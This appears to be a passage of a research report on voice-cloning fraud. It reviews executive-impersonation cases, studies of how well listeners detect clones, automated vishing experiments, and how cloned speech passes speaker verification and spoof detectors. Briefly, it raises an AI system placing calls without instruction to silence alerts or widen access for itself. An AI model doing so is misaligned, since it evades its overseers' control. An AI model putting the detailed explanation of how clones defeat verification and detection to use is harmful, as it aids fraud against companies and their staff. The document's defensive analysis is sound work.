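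- At the advertising group WPP, criminals opened a WhatsApp account with a photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting. The Guardian reported in May 2024 that they played a cloned voice and YouTube footage of another executive, while imitating Read only in the chat window. They asked the target, who ran one of WPP's agencies, to set up a new business, hoping to obtain money and personal details.
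- A Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages in the name of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a confidential acquisition. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a call followed in a good imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

Of the three, only the Ferrari executive is known to have doubted the voice, and he still needed to ask a question to be sure. The LastPass employee didn't need to judge the voice.

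In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior US officials since April in texts and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the recipients were current or former officials, or people who knew them. The senders tried to build rapport and then get into the recipients' personal accounts, often by sending a link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging service. They could then use a compromised account to impersonate its owner to that person's contacts. Because the aim was access, this campaign is closer than payment fraud to the risk for AI operators. In its notice, the FBI did not say how many accounts the senders had broken into.

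### How strong the evidence is

In most of these cases, the evidence of fraud is much stronger than the evidence that a voice was cloned. A bank transfer leaves records, but an ordinary phone call may leave only a log entry and someone's memory of it. To show that a voice was synthetic, an investigator would need a recording to analyse, voice files or software on a suspect's computer, or testimony from someone who took part. The reports on Arup, Fideuram and the energy firm describe no published forensic test, and neither do the ABC News reports on the New York indictment.

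A conviction in New York might not settle the question either, because the jury wouldn't need to decide how the defendants produced each voice. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money by false pretences, and an impostor can make those pretences in their own voice. Prosecutors have used the same charge against executive impersonation in general. A trial could still produce detailed evidence about the tools.

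Victims' descriptions of the voice are also weak evidence of its quality. Il Giornale wrote that AI had reproduced Nastasi's voice perfectly, but the only known listener is the man it fooled. He heard it on the phone, after a message had led him to expect a call about the deal. A mediocre clone or even a talented mimic might have been enough. People who lose money also have a reason to stress how convincing the imitation was, because it makes them look less careless. Companies that sell deepfake protection benefit from the same emphasis.

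Retellings can further exaggerate AI's role. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* claims that "there were no humans behind the call" to Molesini. Reuters, the article's source, reported only that the callers used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. TechSpot's version would mean that an AI agent, rather than a person using a clone, held the conversation. None of the company cases here offers good evidence of such an agent, let alone of an AI system that made a call without instruction.

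The known cases are not a fair sample, so it is hard to tell how common these frauds are. Companies have good reasons to hide a loss. The press took more than three months to identify Arup, and Fideuram's case became public through a newspaper. A company that resisted an attempt may be glad to talk about it, but most failed attempts probably end with a deleted message that nobody records. Journalists are also more likely to cover a fraud when it involves a famous company, a very large sum or AI. The published cases therefore can't show how often attempts succeed or how quickly the problem is growing.

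Reported cases are also biased toward payment fraud. A successful payment fraud usually comes to light within days or weeks, when somebody checks the accounts and finds money missing. If a caller persuaded an AI system's operator to widen an account's permissions or silence an alert, no money would be missing, and the company might never learn that the request was false. The absence of such cases from the news is therefore only weak evidence that they don't happen.

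### What the cases have in common

| Case | First contact and pretext | What the voice added | Who acted | What stopped or exposed it | Lost and recovered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | Phone call about an urgent supplier payment | Made the request as the parent company's chief | The firm's chief executive | Promised repayment never came; odd phone number | €220,000; no recovery from the criminals reported | Insurer's account; firm unnamed |
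| Arup, January 2024 | Message about a secret transaction | Overcame doubts, together with video of colleagues | Finance employee | Check with head office, after payment | About HK$200m; no recovery reported | Police; Arup confirmed the fakes but not the sum |
| LastPass, 2024 | WhatsApp calls, texts and voicemail, with urgency | Imitated the chief executive | Nobody | Employee distrusted the channel and the urgency | None | The company's own account |
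| WPP, 2024 | WhatsApp account, then a Teams meeting about a new business | Made a second executive seem present | Nobody | Target's vigilance | None | Chief executive's email, reported by the Guardian |
| Ferrari, July 2024 | WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition | Supported the messages | Nobody | Question about a book | None | Bloomberg's report |
| Moratti, February 2025 | Approach in a minister's name about a ransom | Lent a minister's authority | Moratti himself | Investigators traced the money | Nearly €1m; almost all recovered | Press reports; Moratti spoke publicly |
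| US officials' contacts, 2025 | Texts and voice messages to build rapport | Made the official seem genuine | Not published | FBI warning | Aim was account access | FBI notice |
| Fideuram, February 2026 | WhatsApp message about an urgent foreign deal | A known lawyer confirmed the deal | Chairman ordered, finance director paid | Internal controls, after payment | €95m; €53m–59m recovered or frozen | Unnamed sources; court seizure; open investigation |
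| New York indictment, 2024–2026 | Message about a confidential deal | Fake chief executive, then fake lawyer, confirmed it | Mostly accounting staff | One payment stopped by an operations department | Over $129m; no recovery reported | Allegations awaiting trial |

In five of the nine rows (Arup, WPP, Ferrari, Fideuram and the New York victims), the fraud began in writing and the voice came later to support it. This order suits the criminals because they can explain the deal in writing at whatever length it needs. At Fideuram, for example, an email gave the account numbers. They then need the voice only briefly, to make the message seem genuine. Because the victim already expects a call from a particular person, they may pay less attention to who is speaking than to what to do next.

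Voice cloning also makes people's caution work against them. The Arup employee was right to doubt the first message, and he resolved that doubt in a meeting where he seemed to see and hear his colleagues. This would once have been a sensible check, but the people who sent the message had also arranged the meeting.

Secrecy is explicit in the accounts of Arup, Ferrari and the New York victims, while those of Fideuram and LastPass stress urgency. The pretext of a confidential deal explains why the request is unusual and bypasses normal procedure. It also discourages the victim from asking a colleague, who might quickly recognise the story as false. Urgency has some of the same effect because it leaves less time to ask. AI companies may be especially exposed to a secrecy pretext because they have real secrets about unreleased models and security problems. An instruction not to discuss a project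 with the rest of the team would sound more ordinary there than at a company with fewer secrets.

At Fideuram and the New York investment firm, staff who handled the payments raised the alarm, not the people who had believed the request. As far as the reports show, the impostors had never spoken to these staff, who saw only unusual transfers and so could not be influenced by a convincing voice. At large companies, a payment usually passes through such staff. A request to an AI operator may not get a similar check if one person can grant the access or change the monitoring setting without anyone else looking at it.

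## How well listeners detect cloned voices and resist their requests

The fraud cases don't show how much a cloned voice adds to a convincing story. In experiments, researchers know which voices are synthetic and can compare them with real ones. They have measured whether a voice sounds human, whether it sounds like a particular person, and whether the listener does what the caller asks. One result may not predict another, since an employee may realise that a machine is calling and still do what it asks.

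### Clones of strangers

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested identity and naturalness on the same set of voices. They took recordings of 220 Americans and cloned each person's voice with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, using the person's answers to only two prompts. They then had each clone repeat things the person had said in other recordings.

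In the identity test, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one of the two was a clone, the median listener still answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

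Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So the clones were more convincing as copies of a particular speaker than as human speech, although the listeners who judged identity had no particular reason to suspect a fake.

The clips averaged about five seconds. Listeners could more easily tell real voices from synthetic ones when clips were longer or unscripted, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. But in the identity test, longer clips made people more likely to answer "same", including when one voice was a clone. A long conversation might therefore help an employee notice that a voice is artificial, or it might strengthen the impression that the voice is the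 boss's.

Clones soon did better on naturalness. In October 2024, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues played 50 British residents 40 human voices and a clone of each, made from about four minutes of speech (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 2025). The clones could sound as real as the human voices. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both sets, so listeners lost some cues they might have used in a normal conversation. Listeners also rated the AI voices as more dominant than the human ones. That might help someone imitating a manager, though the study used sentences about rainbows and didn't test whether listeners would follow instructions.

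### Newer voices in a listening game

The largest of these listening experiments is an online game that anyone can play. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players. Each round presented either a real clip or a fake from one of 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems, with equal probability. Players could replay the clip as often as they liked and saw the correct answer after each round.

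Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game with 472 players and 13 older systems, but they correctly accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. The newest kinds of voice were harder to spot. Players recognised 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services and 65.9% of those from speech language models, compared with 75.4% for an older type of text-to-speech. Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5% of the time.

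Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more distrustful of all recordings, not worse at hearing flaws in synthetic speech. Part of the change may have arisen because the 2026 game took some of its real speech from collections published after the 2021 study, and those recordings may sound less natural. The game also used hard-to-spot systems more often than easy ones, so its averages don't describe a typical fake.

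Unlike the game and the earlier tests, *Can You Tell It's AI?* used the kind of speech an employee would hear from a criminal, though on a much smaller scale. Twenty-two Americans listened to 16 clips, each 10 to 15 seconds long, from the openings of scam calls about banking, tax, a lottery and a prize. Two human speakers and two synthetic voices read the same scripts, once calmly and once with urgency.

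Participants were right 37.5% of the time. Chance accuracy of 50% is not a fair benchmark, because they could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for about five of the eight human ones. Many participants treated "um", pauses and small stumbles as signs of a real person, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both kinds of voice. The synthetic voices were stock voices rather than clones, so the experiment tested only whether they sounded human.

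### Suspicion is not the same as discernment

A listener who calls every voice artificial will catch every clone and learn nothing. To separate real discrimination from general suspicion, psychologists use signal detection theory. It compares the hit rate $H$, the share of AI voices that listeners call AI, with the false alarm rate $F$, the share of human voices that they also call AI. Sensitivity is

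$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means that the listener can't tell the two apart. A $d'$ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct for someone with no leaning towards either answer.

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults recruited to represent the country's internet users. They randomly assigned each participant to one of 37 conditions. Each participant heard or read one call, and the voices came from six AI systems or from human speakers.

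Listeners called the AI voices AI 70.3% of the time, which sounds respectable. But they recognised human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the condition. The false alarm rate was therefore between 54.2% and 75.7%, which gives:

- at best, $d' = z(0.703) - z(0.542) = 0.53 - 0.11 \approx 0.4$
- at worst, $d' = z(0.703) - z(0.757) = 0.53 - 0.70 \approx -0.2$

These participants were suspicious, but they had little ability to tell AI callers from human ones. The calculation is approximate because the 70.3% pools several AI voices, while the human figures come from separate conditions with different listeners. That mismatch could easily produce the slightly negative value, so the value doesn't show that people heard a difference and misjudged which voices were AI.

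The same formula puts the other experiments on one scale, again using pooled percentages:

| Experiment | AI voices called AI | Human voices called AI | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |
| Barrington and colleagues, ElevenLabs clones | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.7 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.9 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial voices only | 61.3% | 35.9% | 0.6 |
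| Heiding and colleagues, mostly scam calls | 70.3% | 54.2–75.7% | 0.4 to −0.2 |

These figures weaken Müller and Choong's conclusion that listeners have only become more distrustful. If players had only become more suspicious, their accuracy on fakes would have risen. It fell slightly, and $d'$ dropped from 1.2 to 0.9, so the players in 2026 also found real and fake speech harder to tell apart.

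Low sensitivity is even more of a problem at work, where nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose an operator takes 1,000 calls, 10 of them in cloned voices, and judges them as Heiding's listeners did at their best. The operator would correctly suspect 7 of the cloned calls and wrongly suspect 537 of the 990 genuine ones. That many false alarms would be unworkable, but a more trusting operator would miss more clones.

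### Whether the listener complies

Heiding and colleagues also asked participants whether they would do what the caller wanted. Overall, 16.5% answered yes or were unsure, so the share who answered yes is smaller. The most successful call used the cloned voice of a "sister" in distress, with 36.1% answering yes or unsure. Calls about a MasterCard or Gmail account were the least successful. The odds of a yes or unsure answer were 5.33 times as high for the sister call as for the MasterCard call, which implies that about 10% gave one of those answers to the MasterCard call.

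The sister result does not measure how well clones deceive relatives. The researchers could hardly have cloned the voice of every participant's sister, so people presumably had to imagine that they knew the voice. The story also differed from those in the other calls, and it probably accounts for much of the effect. A human stranger asking for a donation did nearly as well, at 32.6%.

Participants' ratings of how persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured, whether or not participants thought the voice was AI. The same people also said whether they would comply, so the two answers may partly reflect one overall impression. Still, the result suggests that recognising a synthetic voice doesn't reliably lead people to refuse.

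An earlier experiment with live calls supports this more directly. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an automated caller from a GPT-4 model and commercial speech services. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a list of its public and confidential details. Each secretary took three calls, two of them harmless. In the other, the caller posed as a partner firm's chief executive, an IT specialist or someone from human resources, and tried to get the direct number of the invented company's chief executive, or the secretary's password or social security number.

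In all, 124 of the 240 secretaries (52%) gave the information. The result depended heavily on what the researchers had told them beforehand, with 60 people in each group:

| Instructions to the secretary | Gave the information |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 (77%) |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| The same rule, with examples such as passwords and direct numbers | 23 (38%) |
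| A stronger warning that phone scammers had already attacked the company | 20 (33%) |

The secretaries in the least-warned group had heard no rule against complying, so the 77% overstates how many real employees would comply. It is more worrying that one-third of the most-warned group complied, including six of the 20 people whom the caller asked for a password.

These voices were not clones. After the researchers revealed that the callers were automated, 197 of the 240 secretaries (82%) said they had realised it immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 124 secretaries gave up the information, at least 81 of them must have been among those 197 (197 + 124 − 240). Some may have falsely claimed to have known all along, and some may have noticed only during a harmless call. Even so, many people seem willing to help a caller they believe to be a machine. This isn't foolish in itself, because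 legitimate companies use automated callers too.

Of the 116 who gave nothing away, 48 offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked for the request by email, and the automated caller hung up. These 48 neither refused nor accused the caller of anything. An employee can respond this way politely without deciding whether the voice is real.

### What an automated call costs

Figueiredo and colleagues estimated the running cost at $0.39 per scam call. Dividing that by the success rates gives $0.50 to $1.16 per successful call, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned the secretary. These figures don't include the cost of building the system or finding out whom to call. The participants also had no real secrets to lose.

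Heiding and colleagues estimated the profit per hour from scamming the public. At US wages, a scammer who employed human callers would lose $27 an hour. AI callers with Llama, OpenAI or Play.AI voices would also lose money, while those with Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs voices would make a profit of between $1 and $3 an hour. Building the system would take an estimated 260 hours of engineering, which would cost $16,120 at $62 an hour. To earn that back, the caller would have to run continuously for 226 days with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini or 655 with Sesame.

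This is close to break-even, but the software can hold many conversations at once, which a human caller can't. Ten simultaneous calls with the same returns would recover the development cost with ElevenLabs in about 23 days. Heiding and colleagues see this ability to scale as the main danger today, rather than superhuman persuasion.

The comparison with US wages favors AI because phone scammers can hire people in lower-wage countries. *The economics of replacing call center workers with AIs* calculates that one commercial voice agent, at $5.40 an hour, is competitive with call-centre pay in South Africa, but that people are still cheaper in most developing countries. Heiding responded to this objection by citing the team's earlier work on email phishing, in which AI was more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries. That finding may not apply to phone calls, which require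 speech generation and live conversation.

Criminals already use AI agents for voice phishing. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes Balonx, a kit that researchers at the security firm Group-IB discovered. In its calls, a language model holds the whole conversation as an invented bank representative named Carolina. A person directs the AI agent, and Carolina is not a clone of anyone real.

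The cost of the call hardly matters in an attack on an AI company, because a thief who wants a model's weights can afford to pay a skilled human caller. Automation would help the thief target many employees at once. For an AI system acting without instruction, it matters more that it can make the call without a human accomplice.

### Trained staff, live calls and familiar colleagues

None of these experiments tested the people who run AI systems, who may well be more careful than online volunteers. But technical experience does little to help people recognise AI voices. In Müller and Choong's game, players who rated themselves as IT experts scored about four percentage points higher than everyone else. Heiding and colleagues found that people who often used AI recognised AI voices no better than people who never did (51.2% against 54.4%).

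Training listeners also brings small gains. Accuracy in the game rose from 67% in a player's first five rounds to 71% after 15 rounds, then levelled off at around 20 rounds even though players received immediate feedback. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people in English and Mandarin and found that hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped only slightly. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, the nine people who had attended cybersecurity awareness programmes misjudged 9.6 of the 16 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

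Telling people what not to disclose had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate of Figueiredo's automated caller from 77% to 33%. The two kinds of training were judged by different outcomes, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an AI company would probably gain more from clear rules about what staff may do on a call than from teaching them to spot fakes. The secretaries had also watched the warning only minutes before the call, and employees trained months earlier may not remember it as well.

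A cloned voice may be easier or harder to detect on a live call than in a recording. An employee can ask questions, and a slow or clumsy reply may expose the caller. In three-quarters of the calls, Figueiredo's system averaged up to 2.1 seconds of silence before replying, and several secretaries mentioned the delays. Current speech models can reply much faster, so fewer people might notice delays now. Barrington and colleagues also point out that their listeners gave the voice their full attention, whereas someone on a real call has to deal with what the caller is saying.

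A familiar number may matter as much as a familiar voice. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) made pre-recorded scam calls to people at a university. According to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), those who entered social security digits and answered a follow-up survey said the company name on the caller display had helped convince them, though most had remained suspicious. Mandiant's testers also faked the number they called from.

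The largest gap in the evidence concerns voices the listener already knows. Barrington's listeners compared a clone with a stranger's voice they had heard seconds before, while an operator would compare it with a memory formed over months or years. Familiarity could help, because a close colleague knows the accent and speech habits that cloning systems often get wrong. But CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* suggests, based on tests with imitated celebrities, that personal experience of a speaker may make a listener less objective.

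*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to the real situation. Its 14 participants were seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The combination was highly persuasive, particularly in stories about family emergencies. The sample was tiny, and because the researchers used the familiar voice and the trusted number together, the result can't show how much each contributed.

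Work relationships are usually less close than these, which may be a disadvantage. In interviews with seven victims of deepfake fraud, reported in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab found that people more readily believed impersonations of someone moderately familiar and less often checked them. Seven interviews can't establish a general rule, but the description fits many managers and executives. Their staff may recognise their voices from company meetings but not know them well enough to notice when something is slightly off, and may feel awkward about calling back to check.

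## How speaker verification works and how cloned speech passes it

Speaker verification software compares the sound of a call with a stored sample. It doesn't evaluate the caller's story, so flattery and pressure don't affect it, and its errors are easier to measure than a human listener's. But a good clone produces very nearly the sound that the software needs for a match.

### From enrolment to decision

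An organisation first enrols each user by recording some of their speech. A neural network converts the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers of the same kind that can steer a cloning system, and the organisation stores it. Banks often call the stored list a voiceprint, as the Irish bank AIB does in *What is Voice ID?*, a page for its customers. A single recording may be noisy or untypical, so some systems average the embeddings from several recordings, as Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues (2024) did in *ASASVIcomtech*. If an impostor enrols in the user's name, the system will accept the impostor from then on.

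When a caller claims to be the user, the same network computes an embedding from the new speech. The system then calculates the cosine similarity $s$ of the two embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher the more alike they are. It accepts the caller if $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ that the organisation chose in advance. Background noise, the phone and the speaker's health all affect the sound, so no two recordings of one person give exactly the same embedding, and the threshold has to allow for some variation.

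This allows two kinds of error. In a false rejection, the system turns away the real user, and in a false acceptance it lets in somebody else. NIST calls these a false non-match and a false match. Suppose an organisation tests its system with ten calls from an enrolled user and ten from other people, and gets these invented scores:

- user: 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.44
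- other people: 0.55, 0.47, 0.41, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.05

| Threshold | User's calls rejected | Other people's calls accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.50, both error rates are 10%. Researchers call this shared rate the equal error rate and often use it to compare systems; lower is better. An organisation would rarely choose that threshold. NIST notes that designers usually favour a low false match rate, because a wrongly rejected user can try again or prove their identity in another way.

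### Why a clone passes

This calculation measures only how close the call is to the enrolled voice, and does not test whether a live person is speaking. Cloning developers aim to match the target's voice, so better clones tend to get higher scores from the verifier.

In the example above, a clone that scored 0.65 would pass at all three thresholds. Raising the threshold to 0.66 would stop it, but the system would then reject four of the user's own ten calls and still accept a clone that scored 0.70.

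The verifier may also accept a clone that would sound odd to someone who knows the speaker well, because embeddings mostly don't capture accent and rhythm.

### The January 2026 study

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often cloned speech passes speaker verification. They picked 25 men and 25 women from a public collection of Mandarin speech and used 20 minutes of each person's real speech to train three open-source cloning systems. RVC is a voice converter, while Bert-VITS2 and GPT-SoVITS generate speech from text. The researchers then made 20 minutes of cloned speech per person with each of them.

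The verifier used ECAPA-TDNN, a common type of network for computing speaker embeddings. The researchers trained it on more than a million VoxCeleb recordings and set a threshold strict enough that only 0.01% of ordinary impostors should pass.

| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |

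Real recordings of the same speaker typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and the average Bert-VITS2 clone fell within that range. Even the RVC clones passed about 4,300 times as often as ordinary impostors should have (43.1 / 0.01). The strict threshold was a poor guide to security because it was set using speakers who were not trying to imitate anyone.

An attacker may also get more than one try. If attempts were independent, three attempts with RVC would succeed at least once 82% of the time ($1 - 0.569^3$). Attempts on one person are not independent, since a system that clones a voice badly once will probably do so again. Still, the possibility of repeated attempts is a good reason to block an account after a few failures. For the biometrics it permits, NIST allows at most five consecutive failures before a delay, or ten if the system has an effective check for fakes.

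The experiment supports a narrower claim than Hong and colleagues make when they write that cloning models trained on "very small samples" can bypass commercial systems. The verifier they describe is a research model they trained themselves, and a bank's system may do better or worse. Twenty minutes of speech is also much more than the few seconds newer cloning models need. Hong and colleagues list GPT-SoVITS as needing only 30 seconds to two minutes, but they didn't test how often its clones pass with that little speech. They also don't report how many real users the strict threshold would reject.

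The general result is still believable, because other researchers had found much the same thing. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) tested another ECAPA-TDNN verifier on English speech in *ASVspoof 5*, a report on a public competition. The verifier's equal error rate was about 5% against ordinary impostors and much higher against synthetic and converted voices. Joseph Cox also got into his own Lloyds account with a voice clone in 2023, which shows that a clone could get past at least one bank's working system.

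Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, also found weaknesses in systems where the verifier reveals its scores.

### Adding a spoof detector

A spoof detector decides whether speech is bona fide, meaning it comes from a live human speaker, or is synthetic, converted or replayed. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector doesn't establish who is speaking. It can't replace the verifier, because a stranger using their own voice would pass. A system that combines the two accepts a caller only if the voice matches and the speech seems bona fide.

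One way to do this is to run the tests in sequence. Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, put the detector first and the verifier second, and a caller has to pass both. Another way is to merge the two results into one score. Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, multiply them:

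$$s_{\text{combined}} = \sigma(s) \cdot p_{\text{bona fide}}$$

Here $p_{\text{bona fide}}$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that the speech is bona fide, and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the cosine score into a positive number. With invented inputs and a threshold of 0.60, the rule works like this:

| Caller | Cosine score | $\sigma(s)$ | $p_{\text{bona fide}}$ | Combined score | Result |
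|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.65 | Accepted |
| Stranger in their own voice | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.51 | Rejected |
| Clone that the detector catches | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Rejected |
| Clone that the detector misses | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.64 | Accepted |

The stranger's score is close to the user's because a cosine score lies between −1 and 1, which keeps $\sigma(s)$ between about 0.27 and 0.73. The threshold has to fit in the narrow gap between the two scores. The clone that the detector misses scores almost the same as the real user, so nearly all the protection against a good clone comes from the detector.

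Whichever way a system combines the tests, a clone's overall chance of success is:

P(accepted) = P(passes verification) × P(detector misses it, given that it passed verification)

If 80% of clones pass verification and the detector misses 10% of those, then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8%, of all clones get past both checks. This calculation uses the detector's miss rate among clones that pass verification, which may be higher than its miss rate among all clones, because a better cloning system may produce speech that is both more like the target and more natural. If the detector misses 10% of all clones, the worst case is that all of those also pass verification, so 10% get past both checks.

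The detector that Hong and colleagues tested shows how much depends on the second term. They trained it on speech from the same three cloning systems, and its equal error rate on new speakers was 0.83%. The rate rose to 24.84% on eight text-to-speech systems that were not in the training data. That test used only 157 real and 169 synthetic clips, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

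If a cloning system passed verification as often as Bert-VITS2, and the detector's errors were unrelated to the verifier's, its clones would pass both checks about 0.7% of the time if the system was familiar to the detector (0.827 × 0.0083) and 21% of the time if it wasn't (0.827 × 0.2484). These figures are only illustrative, because Hong and colleagues never tested the eight unfamiliar systems against the verifier. At the same setting, the detector would also reject about a quarter of real callers, too many for any help desk to tolerate for long.

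Moderate background noise also raised the detector's error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, although training on noisy speech brought it back down to 2.55%. Audio compression made almost no difference, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the detector would work for phone banking. But the strongest compression they tried left 100 kilobits per second. The telephone-quality formats in Wang and colleagues' competition used roughly 4 to 25, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on ordinary calls.

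### Weighing the errors against each other

A spoof detector gives the system a second way to reject a real user. If the verifier rejects 5% of real users and the detector rejects 5% of the rest, the system rejects 9.75% of real users in total (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). Whether the detector is worth these extra rejections depends on how often callers use cloned voices and how much damage those calls do.

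Researchers used to summarise a combined system by putting ordinary impostors and spoofs into one group and reporting a single equal error rate. The result depended on how many of each the test happened to contain. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a cost function that makes these choices explicit. The name stands for "architecture-agnostic detection cost function", because it works for any system that produces a single score:

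$$\text{a-DCF} = C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi_{\text{tar}}\,P_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{fa,non}}\,\pi_{\text{non}}\,P_{\text{fa,non}} + C_{\text{fa,spf}}\,\pi_{\text{spf}}\,P_{\text{fa,spf}}$$

The first term covers real users whom the system misses, the second covers impostors it accepts when they use their own voices, and the third covers spoofs it accepts. In each term, $P$ is the error rate measured in a test, $\pi$ is the assumed share of all calls that come from that kind of caller, and $C$ is the cost of one such error. ASVspoof 5 used the following values, and the *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) set the same ones for a later competition:

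| Kind of caller | Error | Share of calls, $\pi$ | Cost, $C$ | Weight, $C \times \pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | Rejected | 0.9405 | 1 | 0.9405 |
| Impostor in their own voice | Accepted | 0.0095 | 10 | 0.095 |
| Spoof | Accepted | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |

To make the result easier to read, researchers divide it by the cost of accepting every caller or the cost of rejecting every caller, whichever is lower. Accepting every caller has a cost of 0.095 + 0.5 = 0.595, and rejecting every caller has a cost of 0.9405, so they divide by 0.595. A perfect system then scores 0, and a system that scores 1 is no better than one that accepts everyone.

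Suppose a verifier rejects 3% of users and accepts 1% of ordinary impostors and 80% of clones. Its normalised cost is (0.9405 × 0.03 + 0.095 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 0.595 ≈ 0.72. Adding a detector might cut accepted clones to 8%, which would reduce the cost to about 0.15 even if the share of rejected users rose to 5%.

Real systems show a similar gain. On the ASVspoof 5 test, the organisers' verifier scored 0.6869 without a detector, and the best combined system scored 0.0756.

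But these scores get much worse on unfamiliar data. The sequential system by Farhadipour and colleagues scored 0.0375 on speech from the collection used to train its detector and 0.4088 on ASVspoof 5. Kurnaz and colleagues' best system went from 0.0515 on one WildSpoof test set to 0.2163 on the final one, and they suggest that harder or unfamiliar conditions may explain the difference. The score-multiplying system, published in October 2026, did better on ASVspoof 5, at 0.092, but the researchers had trained that version on the competition's own training data. Although the fakes in the test came from different attacks, the recordings came from the same larger collection, so the test was easier than one using speech from a completely new source.

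Published scores are also somewhat optimistic because researchers usually report the cost at whichever threshold makes it lowest. They can find that threshold only after seeing the correct answers, but an organisation has to set its threshold before the calls come in.

The competition weights may not suit a company that protects AI models. Few such companies would expect one call in 20 to be a spoof, but accepting a single spoof could do them far more harm than rejecting ten employees. The result depends only on the share of calls that are spoofs multiplied by the relative harm of accepting one. A company that expects one spoof in 10,000 calls, and considers accepting it 5,000 times as bad as rejecting an employee, would get the same weight, 0.5. If it considers the theft of a model a million times as bad, the weight becomes 100, and even a very good detector might not make voice worth using.

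### What standards bodies and banks allow

The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63B-4, bans voice comparison even in systems that add a spoof detector or a second factor. NIST allows other biometrics, but it requires facial recognition systems to check for fakes and recommends the same for fingerprints and irises. Tests should show that these systems accept fewer than 7% of the fakes presented to them. Clones from all three systems in the January study were accepted at many times that rate, and the combined system in the example above would narrowly miss the limit by accepting 8%.

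The guidelines bind US federal agencies. Private companies can choose to follow them and can also seek outside certification. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported in July 2026 that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, had published certification criteria for this volume.

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has been more permissive. When a customer complained that the bank Halifax would not explain why voice recognition was unavailable to him, the ombudsman decided that a bank's security systems are "primarily a matter for its commercial judgment". The decision settled one customer service complaint and did not assess whether voice recognition is safe.

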